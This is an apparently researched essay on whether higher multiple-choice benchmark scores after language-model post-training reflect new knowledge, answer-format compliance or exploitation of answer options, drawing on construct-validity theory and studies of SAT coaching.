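# Do Higher Multiple-Choice Scores After Post-Training Show New Capability or Better Test-Taking?

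## How a multiple-choice score is produced and what post-training changes

A multiple-choice benchmark is a set of exam questions with listed answer options, which developers use to gauge what a language model knows and how well it reasons. The same model usually scores differently before and after the alignment training that turns it into an assistant. Researchers call a loss of measured capability caused by this training an alignment tax, and some call a gain after it an alignment bonus. Both terms refer to measured capability because the score also depends on how the tester presents the question and extracts an answer.

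### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so it responds to a prompt by continuing the text. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which two models received the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both models named George W. Bush. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that same base model, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

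Post-training covers everything after the base stage, and Lambert divides it by method. Instruction tuning is supervised training on pairs of instructions and good responses, which mainly teaches the form of question and answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give responses that people prefer. In Lambert's account, it mostly changes style and improves capability less. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model when a program can confirm its result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. This method is the most likely of the three to improve reasoning, but it probably teaches format as well, because the program has to find the answer in the response before it can reward the model.

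### MMLU, and how to score one item

The standard example of a multiple-choice benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled it from freely available practice questions and similar sources, and described it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90%. Developers now often report scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten options per question, but MMLU is still used. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), for example, analyses 4,272 models' answers to MMLU questions.

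One high-school mathematics item is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, since 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. Someone who subtracts but forgets to add one will choose A. Anyone who notices that the list has far more than 23 numbers can rule out C and D without counting, then guess between A and B with a 50% chance of being right.

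Testers can put this item to a model in several ways. In "cloze" scoring, they show the question without the options, compute the probability the model assigns to each full answer text ("75", "76" and so on) as a continuation, and take the most probable. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluation, describes the complications. A long answer is less probable than a short one merely because it is long, so testers divide the log-probability by the number of characters or tokens, or compare it with the probability of the same text without the question. No correction works for an option like "none of the above", because the model never sees the other options.

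Letter scoring lists the options in the prompt and compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU this way. Because the method ignores all other tokens, a model can get credit even if it wouldn't have written a letter. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example where the most likely next token was "Zygote", but the model still got the point because the right letter ranked highest among the four. Under the remaining method, where the model writes a response and software reads the letter from it, "Zygote" would score no points.

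The scoring method can change a score by more than most training does. Hugging Face ran three public implementations of MMLU on the same base model, LLaMA-65B. The model scored 63.7% when it had to produce the letter, 63.6% when the code compared letter probabilities, and 48.8% when the code compared the probabilities of each letter together with its full answer text. GPT-NeoX-20B, a much weaker model, scored higher on the full-text version (33.3%) than on the two letter-based ones (about 26% each). *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 models averaged 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by cloze on MMLU without worked examples. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, cloze gave the higher average, 70.8% compared with 34.4% by letter.

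A weak model can do better on full answer texts because answering by letter is a separate skill that it may not have learned yet. Gu and colleagues followed one base model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. Its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until it had trained on roughly 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. The model had therefore learned some of the subject matter before it could show this by choosing a letter. A base model can also learn to answer by letter before any post-training begins.

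Post-training creates a different problem for letter scoring. An assistant may open with a preamble such as "Sure", so first-token probabilities are a poor guide to the answer it goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most likely letter with the written answer for six tuned models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU items, and accuracy was 41.0% from the text against 34.9% from the letters. For the Mistral models, the gap in accuracy was under one point. A developer who scored Llama-2-7B by letter before and after tuning could have recorded an alignment tax of up to six points that was absent from the written answers users see.

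### Why the two models seldom sit the same test

A tester can also help a model by showing it what an answer looks like. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before it, usually five for MMLU. A base model can then continue the pattern with a letter. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with five examples. Five examples can hardly teach a model law or chemistry, so most of that gain probably comes from seeing the answer format.

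Assistant models also use a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The template is used throughout an assistant's tuning, but the base model generally was not trained with it. A tester can therefore give both models the same raw text, which is unfamiliar to the assistant, or give each its usual format, which makes the tests differ. Papers differ on whether to include the template. *LLM DNA* (2025), a method for tracing which models descend from which, treats leaving it out as the fairer comparison. *MobileMoE* (2026) reports that a protocol with the template lowered MMLU-Pro scores for 9 of 13 tuned models, and drops that protocol. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) keeps the template and turns each of the five MMLU examples into a short exchange between user and assistant.

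The tester then has to extract the answer from the response, usually with a set of text patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a cascade of these patterns with a second language model that picks out the letter. Testers disagree about how to score responses in which the search finds no answer. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) counts them as wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) does too, arguing that failing to give a readable answer is partly a failure to follow instructions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) instead sends them to a judge model and excludes any that the judge cannot resolve. Both policies are defensible, but an improvement in format alone will raise the score if unreadable answers count as wrong, and barely change it if they go to a judge.

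These choices tend to differ between base and post-trained models. Lambert notes that likelihood scoring is more common for base models, while generated answers are standard after post-training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses both methods. It tested its base models on five-shot MMLU with probability scoring, but graded the reasoning versions on their benchmarks using a different evaluation program, with a language model as judge. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 73.5% on MMLU-Pro with five examples, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 87.5% for the post-trained version at its maximum reasoning effort. The 14-point gap combines whatever post-training added with the benefit of extended reasoning at test time and the effect of any difference in prompting and answer extraction, so the two scores alone don't show how much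 came from post-training.

Whether a tuned model outscores its base model can even depend on the set-up. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with free-form answers, tuned models led when the prompt included worked examples and trailed without them, by 32.7% for LLaMA3-70B. This comparison was also unequal, because it used different methods to get answers from the base and tuned models.

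### A simple formula for generated answers

A little arithmetic shows how much room format has. Let K be the share of items the model knows, k the number of options, and c the share of responses from which the software can read an answer. Suppose the model always picks the right option on items it knows, guesses evenly on the others, and gets nothing for an unreadable response. Then

score = c × (K + (1 − K)/k)

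If a model knows 60% of the items on a four-option test and guesses on the rest, it would score 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70 if every response were readable. If only 70% of its responses are readable, it scores 49%. If post-training then raises readability to 98% and teaches the model nothing else, the score rises to 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%. By contrast, if readability stays at 98% and the share of items it knows rises from 60% to 65%, the score rises from 68.6% to 72.3%, a gain of less than four points.

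Near these values, format and knowledge affect the score about equally per point. One extra point of readability (c) adds about 0.70 points to the score, and one extra point of knowledge (K) adds about 0.74. Format contributes more to the gain in the example because it rose by 28 points and knowledge by only five. That pattern is plausible for a base model that has never had to answer in a fixed form, but implausible for a model that already complies. The score alone doesn't show whether a gain came from format or knowledge, since a model with readability still at 70% would also reach 69% if it knew about 97% of the items.

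If the tester reports c, readers can solve the formula for K to estimate it for the test as a whole, though correcting for guesses on individual questions takes more than this. Reported values of c vary widely. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 tuned models to end their responses with a fixed phrase and the letter. On MMLU, the software failed to find an answer in 0.1% of responses from Qwen-3 32B, 2.6% from Llama-3 8B, 21.8% from Llama-3 3B, and 97.6% from a SmolLM model with 135 million parameters. All of these models had been instruction-tuned, so post-training does not guarantee a readable answer, at least in small models.

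After extracting an answer, the software must also match it to an option. Qwen-3 32B scored 23.8 points lower on multiple-choice tasks under this scoring than under a judge model's verdicts, and 23.3 of those points were lost because the software failed to match the extracted text to the correct option. In the formula, "readable" therefore has to mean both found and recognised. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that pattern-based scoring on MMLU ranks Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, the reverse of human judges' ranking.

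The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, though a model may half-know an answer or favour a particular letter. It also assumes that readability doesn't depend on difficulty, but in the data of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues it does. None of OLMo-3 32B's answers were unreadable on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, but 51.1% were on GPQA, a graduate-level set. The experimenters capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some long workings short. When unreadable responses are concentrated on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, fixing the format raises the score less than the formula predicts.

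Under likelihood scoring, c equals one by construction, but the format problem remains and lowers K. The OLMo model, for example, scored at chance on answer letters when its cloze score was already informative. K also combines knowledge and reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its models score higher on knowledge benchmarks at higher reasoning effort, without further training.

The formula's largest omission is option exploitation, the use of information in the answer options to score higher than the model could by answering freely. The formula assumes a 1/k chance of choosing correctly on each unknown item. A model that can rule out two of the four options, as anyone can with 22 and 23 in the list question, has a 1/2 chance. If it could do that on every unknown item, the model with K = 0.60 and c = 0.98 would score 78% instead of 69% without any added knowledge.

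A rise after post-training can therefore come from added knowledge, added reasoning, format compliance (giving the answer in a form the scoring procedure can read) or option exploitation. A score can also fall even though one of these improved, if another worsened by more. The question is how much each contributes to an observed change.

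## Theory: what a score gain can mean in educational measurement

Schools and testing companies faced this question long before language models existed. A student takes an admissions test, then a coaching course, and scores higher on a retake. The student may have learned some mathematics, become familiar with the test, or picked up tricks for spotting the right option. Researchers in educational measurement developed a theory of what such a gain can mean, based on construct validity. This is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a construct, an unobservable quality such as knowledge of biology.

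### Validating an interpretation rather than a test

In the early 1950s, psychologists mostly validated a test in one of two ways. They correlated its scores with an outcome they cared about, such as success in a job, or they defined a universe of tasks and sampled the test from it. Both methods need an outcome or a set of tasks that people accept as defining the quality being measured. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with qualities that have neither. No single outcome defines anxiety, for example, and arguably no list of questions defines knowledge of biology.

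Cronbach and Meehl proposed working out what else should be true if the score measures the construct, and then checking it. In their example, an imaginary test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results make ambition look like an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct a nomological network. When a prediction from the network fails, the test, the theory of the construct, or the experiment may be at fault.

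They concluded that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same applies to a benchmark. If a model chose the right option on 70% of MMLU items, that is a fact about its responses. The claims that it knows 60% of the material, or that post-training taught it some law, are interpretations, and evidence for one may be useless for the other.

Later theorists merged the separate types of validity into one. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick treated all the evidence about a test, including evidence about the consequences of using it, as bearing on what its scores mean. He divided that question into six aspects: content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) gives examples. For the substantive aspect, testers check whether students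 work a problem out or recall a memorised solution, perhaps by asking them to think aloud. For the external aspect, they check whether a computation test predicts who can give correct change at a till, and whether it correlates more strongly with another computation test than with a reading test.

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, argue that the traditional ways of validating scores are not enough to validate gains when much depends on the result. Suppose a confusing answer sheet lowers the score of every student in a class by ten points. The students are still ranked correctly, so the test looks sound. If half the class then learns to use the sheet, those students gain ten points without learning any more of the subject. A comparison between a base model and the assistant built from it carries the same risk,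 because post-training teaches the model how to answer.

Evidence rarely shows exactly how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The true share therefore lies between 36% and 84%. Dividing a model's gain into knowledge, format and option exploitation will also usually produce bounds rather than exact figures.

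### How a score can mislead

Messick divides the threats to interpreting a test score into two kinds, tests that measure too little and tests that measure too much. Construct underrepresentation is the first kind, in which a test leaves out important parts of the construct. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire on the severity of depression. A 1982 assessment found that it covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria then in use, covered sleep and eating only in part, and left out agitation. Multiple-choice benchmarks also leave something out, since they test whether a model can pick a correct answer from a list but not whether it can produce one.

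Irrelevant difficulty is anything outside the construct that lowers a score. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers get lower scores than their knowledge warrants. Having to answer with a letter can similarly lower the score of a base model that has learned some of the subject but not how to choose A, B, C or D.

Irrelevant easiness raises a score for reasons unrelated to the construct. It arises when an item's wording or format gives away the answer, or when the material happens to be familiar. For example, a pupil may already know the passage in a reading test, or a musician may have practised the piece set for sight-reading. For models, the equivalents are clues in the answer options and contamination, where the training data includes the test's questions or answers.

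Whether something is irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas could distort a test of mathematical knowledge, yet a US council of mathematics teachers counts it as part of a broader "mathematical power". *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* similarly treats memorised solutions as part of the construct in a test of learning word pairs, but not in a test of mentally manipulating objects. Ending a response with a letter on request is part of being a usable assistant but not of knowing chemistry, so a tester who marks unreadable answers as wrong is measuring a mixture of knowledge and usability.

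Option exploitation is also mixed. Rejecting 22 and 23 as the count of the numbers from 25 to 100 takes some arithmetic, so it reflects partial knowledge. Always picking the longest option requires no knowledge of the subject, so it is irrelevant easiness on almost any view of what the test measures.

### Messick's three outcomes of coaching

Cronbach and Meehl already saw coaching as an experiment on the test. They cited the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's distinction between two kinds of coaching effect. If coaching raises both test scores and pupils' intellectual functioning in school, the test is a valid measure of that functioning, but if it improves test-taking and not schoolwork, the test is a poor measure.

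This leaves out students who already understood the subject but misunderstood the test. *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy* (Messick, 1981) covers this case. It describes three possible outcomes of coaching for the SAT, the US college admissions test. Coaching can improve the abilities that the test measures, in which case scores rise in proportion. It can make students more sophisticated test-takers, who recognise the item types, know when to guess and pace themselves well, so their scores rise and become more accurate. Or it can teach artifice, meaning tricks for selecting answers, which pushes scores above the students' real ability.

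Messick thought test-taking tricks played only an incidental role in scores on professionally made tests. That depends on how carefully item writers remove clues to the answer, so his conclusion does not automatically apply to AI benchmarks. MMLU, for example, draws on free practice questions, and collecting questions does not screen their answer options for clues.

*The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) summarises four explanations of why preparation raises scores, which Arendasy and colleagues (2016) distinguished. Test-takers may become familiar with the test and its structure, which corresponds to Messick's sophistication. They may become test-wise, for example by learning to eliminate wrong answers, which corresponds mostly to artifice, although test-wiseness also includes guessing, and Messick counted sensible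 guessing as sophistication. The other two explanations are narrower and broader forms of Messick's genuine improvement. Preparation may teach knowledge of the subject or cognitive skills specific to the test, or it may improve general cognitive abilities.

That last division is useful for language models. If post-training taught a model about law, its scores should rise on law questions and on other law tests. If it improved reasoning in general, scores should rise wherever questions need several steps, in physics as much as in law. Skills specific to the test are harder to classify, because they count as real improvement if the construct is narrow but aren't enough to support a claim about general reasoning.

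The framework of Arendasy and colleagues draws mainly on research into people who take the same cognitive test repeatedly, and Hao and colleagues caution that it may not fully fit other kinds of preparation. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, which also concerns repeated testing, describes a scheme by Lievens and colleagues with nearly the same categories. In that scheme, scores rise because the ability grows, because people learn test-specific strategies such as excluding wrong answers, or because anxiety, unfamiliarity and confusion about the rules no longer interfere with their performance.

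### What each outcome predicts for post-training

Post-training can have any of these effects on a model, and each should affect scores differently when testers change the conditions. The table shows the pattern expected from each effect if it alone raised a model's score on an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark.

| Cause of the rise | Zero-shot and few-shot scores | Free-response questions | Options shown without the question | Other tests of the same subject |
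|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement in knowledge or reasoning | Both rise | Score rises | Little change | Scores rise, whatever the format |
| Familiarity with the test (format compliance) | Zero-shot rises; few-shot changes little | Little change if the marker accepts any wording | Score rises to chance at most | Scores rise only where the format is similar |
| Answer-selection tricks (option exploitation) | Both rise | No change | Score rises above chance if the clues work without the question | Scores rise only where the options contain similar clues |

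Few-shot examples show the base model how to answer, so a gain that comes only from learning the format should mostly disappear when both models get examples. Free-response questions have no options to exploit, but format can still affect scores if the marker accepts only a fixed form of answer. When testers show only the options, without the question, a model can use only clues in the options. A model that learns only the format could still improve on this test. If it guesses at random among four options and its readable responses rise from 70% to 98%, its score would rise from 17.5% to 24.5%, still below the 25% expected from chance. A more knowledgeable model might also improve a little, by ruling out an option that is false whatever the question was.

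The prediction about other tests comes from work on schools. Using a phrase credited to Audrey Qualls, Koretz told Education Week (2008) that real gains carry over to "unfamiliar particulars" and that improvement limited to familiar ones is score inflation.

The formula from the previous section shows roughly how much each kind of change can raise a score. The same base model can answer 60% of the items without guessing. Suppose software can read 70% of its zero-shot responses and 98% of its few-shot ones. If post-training only raises zero-shot readability to 98%, the zero-shot score rises by 19.6 points (from 49.0% to 68.6%) and the few-shot score doesn't change. If it leaves readability unchanged but raises the share of items the model can answer without guessing to 65%, the gains are 2.6 points zero-shot and 3.7 few-shot. If it only teaches the model to rule out two wrong options on every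 item where it has to guess, the gains are 7.0 and 9.8 points.

The few-shot comparison would identify the format gain here, but it could not separate knowledge from option exploitation, because both raise scores under both prompts. Free-response questions would separate those two. With a lenient marker, the model that learned more would score 65%, while the model that learned to exploit the options would stay at 60%. The model that learned to comply with the format would also stay at 60%, so a tester needs both comparisons to tell the three causes apart.

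Even that pair of checks can fail because of contamination. A model that has memorised the benchmark's answers can improve zero-shot, few-shot and on the same questions in free-response form, as if it had learned the subject. It may even recognise an item from its options alone. New questions on the same subject are a better check because memorised answers don't help with them.

Actual post-training is also likely to mix the causes. For example, practice questions in law can teach a model some law, how to reply with a letter, and what wrong options tend to look like. Such test-task training, on material that resembles the test's task but does not contain its questions, may therefore produce all of Messick's outcomes at once. A rise in free-response scores would then show that some of the gain is real, but not that all of it is.

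### When the earlier score was too low

Format compliance and option exploitation both raise a score without adding knowledge. A score gain from better format compliance means that the earlier score was too low, while a gain from option exploitation means that the later score is too high.

The model that knows 60% of the items gained 19.6 points from readability alone. Correcting its scores for guessing but not for readability, using (score − 0.25)/0.75, puts its knowledge at 32% before post-training and 58% after. The later estimate is nearly right, but the earlier one is 28 points too low. If readability had instead been 98% all along and the model had learned to rule out two wrong options on each unknown item, its score would have risen from 68.6% to 78.4% and the estimate from 58% to 71%. The later estimate would then be 11 points too high, because the model would still know only 60%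 of the items.

The National Research Council describes the same asymmetry in students. Validity suffers when students practise on the actual test items or learn strategies that raise scores without improving the skill being tested. Getting used to the format can improve validity, because scores that anxiety had made "invalidly low" become "validly higher".

This also resolves an apparent conflict between Koretz and Messick over gains that come from format alone. Koretz's rule would class such a gain as inflation because it doesn't carry over to unfamiliar tests, while Messick thought it made scores more accurate. The two views are compatible because Koretz's rule applies to the gain and Messick's to the resulting score. It would therefore be wrong to report the 19.6 points as new knowledge or to subtract them from the assistant's score. If anything, the assistant's score is a better estimate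 of what the base model already knew than the base model's own score.

The argument so far assumes that the test is meant to measure knowledge. For a company that needs software to read a model's answers, the base model's 49% was accurate, because the model failed to give usable answers as often as that score implies. For that purpose, learning to follow the answer format is a gain in capability, though a different one from learning law or chemistry.

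### Reading a fall in score

A fall in score after post-training can likewise have three causes. One is that the model has lost knowledge or reasoning ability, and only this cause is an alignment tax in the sense of lost ability. In that case, scores should drop with and without examples in the prompt, on free-response questions, and on other tests of the subject.

Post-training may instead have added an irrelevant difficulty, such as a habit of opening with "Sure" when the tester scores by letter. The score after post-training is then too low, and a different scoring method should recover the lost points.

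A lower score may also mean that the model has lost an irrelevant advantage. Messick lists a propensity to guess among the things that distort scores. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses on the rest scores 70% on average. If post-training teaches it to admit when it doesn't know, and the scorer gives no credit for that, it scores 60%. The model knows as much as before, and the lower score happens to match what it knows. Calling the ten-point fall a tax would be odd, especially since users might well prefer the model that admits ignorance.

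### Validity studies of AI benchmarks

AI researchers have only recently begun to apply this theory. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks or substantially changed existing ones. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, even counting those whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

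Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some items, and 21.1% required output formats that can themselves be difficult for models. They recommend measuring only the intended quality, and they advise developers to test formatting skill separately, allow retries, and check that the software extracts answers accurately. A developer who did this would know how much of a low score came from unreadable answers.

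Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, 60% tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams and 40% on real hospital data. Examiners have refined medical licensing exams over decades by observing people, and a pass is a proxy for a person's readiness to practise. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that a pass means the same for a model. They propose matching exam cases to the records of similar real patients and checking whether a model's accuracy on the exam cases predicts its accuracy on the patient records. In trial experiments with clinical data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular benchmarks.

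This is a demanding test of whether a model can diagnose patients, but it is less informative about why an exam score rose. A model might improve on the exam but not on the records because it learned to exploit answer options, or because the real medicine it learned is not enough to handle messy notes and missing information. The exam would need a different fix in each case.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a thesis that appeared online in February 2026, tries to measure validity. Psychologists often use latent-factor models, which assume that a few unobserved abilities cause people's scores on many tests to rise and fall together. When these methods are applied to language models, the factors mostly reflect model size, since larger models do better on nearly everything. Computer scientists have an alternative based on scaling laws, which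 predict performance from size, but Kearns objects that it ignores measurement error and fits the observed benchmarks too closely.

The thesis combines the two in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, it fitted better than a plain latent-factor model when the comparison accounted for simplicity. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

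Separating ability from size helps researchers compare many models, but a base model and its assistant are normally the same size. A skill that many benchmarks share is a harder problem for that comparison. If every benchmark requires an answer letter, a model that learns to give one will improve on all of them at once, and researchers using a latent-factor model could mistake the improvement for a gain in general ability. They would need benchmarks in several formats to tell the two apart.

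### Whether the constructs exist in models

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people". Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, object to applying such constructs to machines. Test developers calibrate human tests to a specific population, so a model's high score may not mean what the same score means for a person. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read these scores as evidence of human-like traits, and they want tests designed for AI. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, view psychometrics more favourably and recommend its adaptive tests, which involve estimating each item's characteristics and value. The two positions are partly compatible, because researchers can use the statistical methods without assuming that models have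 human traits.

The strength of the objection depends on what a construct has to be. The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this too demanding for language models. Research on their internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition or recalling facts about Paris, but nothing yet that corresponds robustly to reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable performance. Researchers can then test whether those relations hold in models without first deciding whether the attribute is real.

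Researchers may find that some expected correlations don't hold. In people, reasoning correlates with working memory, but some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, though the human theory may also need changing for models. Borsboom replies that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben accepts that they cannot establish a cause, but argues that any causal structure should produce systematic correlations, so a construct that lacks them is doubtful on either account.

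For before-and-after comparisons, the objection limits some claims much more than others. The claim that post-training made a model more intelligent, or ready to practise medicine, relies on relations that psychologists and examiners have established only in people. But saying that it taught the model some biology can mean only that the model now answers more biology questions correctly when testers reword them, remove the options or take them from another exam. Testers can check this directly. Messick's three outcomes also remain distinct even if nothing inside the model resembles human knowledge.

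A small coaching effect in students does not imply a small one in models. A student who knows an answer can nearly always mark the right letter, but the OLMo base model had learned some of the material before it could answer by letter at all. Unfamiliarity with the format can therefore lower a model's score far more than it usually lowers a person's.

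## Experiments and surveys on coached human test-takers

Since the 1950s, researchers have measured how coaching affects students' scores, mostly on the SAT. They usually express the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, which lets them compare different tests. Each SAT section is scored from 200 to 800 with a standard deviation of about 100 points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is about ten points.

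The meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues combines 28 experiments and quasi-experiments, mainly on college admissions tests and tests of English. Every study had a control group that started at a similar level. Preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.42. With that effect, a randomly chosen student who had prepared would outscore a randomly chosen control student about 57% of the time.

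The effects of individual programmes varied far more than that interval suggests. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.37, so if the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of programmes had no effect or lowered scores.

### What the successful courses taught

In Hao and colleagues' data, programmes that taught test-taking skills, such as guessing, eliminating wrong answers and managing time, had an effect of 0.35 on scores, compared with only 0.05 for programmes that did not. The effect was 0.33 for courses on the test's subject and 0.32 for courses that drilled its content and format, while courses on broad knowledge and skills did not raise scores (−0.04). An earlier meta-analysis, from 1983, found its largest effect (0.66) for broad training, but that figure came from a single study.

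Preparation also seemed to work better on tests with multiple-choice questions (0.30) than on tests without them (0.08), as one would expect if students were learning to exploit the options. However, only seven studies used tests without multiple-choice questions, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

These are all comparisons between studies. Nobody randomly assigned courses to teach test-taking skills, and the courses that taught them may have differed in other ways. The result suggests that these skills contribute to the gains, but not that they account for 0.30 of the 0.35.

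Practice tests made no clear difference. Scores rose by 0.19 in programmes with timed practice tests and by about 0.3 in those without. This is odd, because repeated testing does raise scores. Hao and colleagues cite a 1984 meta-analysis of 40 studies by Kulik and colleagues, in which practice on the identical form of a test raised scores by 0.42 and practice on an alternative form by 0.23. People who retake the identical form can remember particular questions, so the difference between these two gains, 0.19, is a rough estimate of how much that memory adds. Familiarity, strategy or practice of the skill itself could explain the other 0.23. Students preparing for a real exam rarely practise on its actual questions, which may be one reason practice tests helped so little.

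Preparation seems to help more when the test format is unfamiliar. *Relationships of Test Item Characteristics to Test Preparation/Test Practice Effects* (Powers, 1986) reviewed ten studies and found that the effect of preparation was strongly related to the item format and to the length and complexity of the directions. This fits the idea that some students lose points because they haven't understood what they are supposed to do.

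Preparation had an effect size of 0.69 for students who had already taken or prepared for the test, compared with 0.06 for those who had not. Hao and colleagues read this as evidence that familiarity helps students prepare. But if getting used to the test were the main source of gains, newcomers should benefit most. The larger figure is based on six effect sizes from four studies, so it may be weak evidence for either interpretation.

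### Why weak comparisons exaggerate the effect

If a student's score rises 40 points after a coaching course, the course may not have caused the whole gain, because the student has also had more schooling since the first sitting and has seen the test before. *Coaching for the SAT* (Powers, 1993) lists crediting the whole gain to the course among the common misconceptions about coaching. According to figures in *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests* (Allalouf and Ben Shakhar), retaking the SAT without coaching raises scores by about a seventh of a standard deviation, or 14 points.

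Researchers can subtract the average gain of everyone who retakes the test, but this only removes what an average student would have gained. Students who sign up for coaching may be more motivated or come from richer families, and may already be improving faster than others. Comparing their gains with national norms counts any extra gain from these differences as an effect of coaching. A matched control group removes some of this bias, and random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups.

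Comparing coached students with national norms can introduce a bias larger than the effect of coaching. In 1983, DerSimonian and Laird found that studies using national norms gave effects four to five times as large as matched or randomised studies did. The matched and randomised studies also had more consistent results, with an estimated effect of ten points, which DerSimonian and Laird thought too small to be of practical importance. If the courses were equally effective in both groups of studies, 75–80% of the apparent effect in the national-norm studies came from the comparison rather than the coaching.

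Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, describes the same problem in a single data set. In the 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission obtained the enrolment records of commercial coaching companies in the New York area. Its Boston office estimated that one company's course raised verbal scores by as much as 55 points. After analysts adjusted for differences in social and academic background, the estimate fell to 30 points. Rock, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, then examined students who had taken a preliminary test and the SAT before starting the course. Their verbal scores were already rising faster than those of other students. After adjusting for this, Rock estimated the effect at 17 points.

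The table shows these estimates and others that Briggs reports, including those from Betsy Jane Becker's widely cited 1990 meta-analysis. All are in SAT points per section.

| Comparison | Verbal | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| FTC data, one company, unadjusted | 55 | 40 |
| FTC data, adjusted for background | 30 | 30 |
| FTC data, also adjusted for earlier progress | 17 | No adjustment proposed |
| Becker, all 70 estimates | About 26 | About 37 |
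| Becker, published studies with control groups | 8 | 19 |
| Median of the randomised studies in Becker's review | 14 | 12 |

Even the 17-point estimate may partly reflect self-selection, because the analysts could adjust only for differences they could measure. *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT*, a review of research up to the FTC study, attributes the FTC's estimate of 20 to 30 points to both coaching and self-selection.

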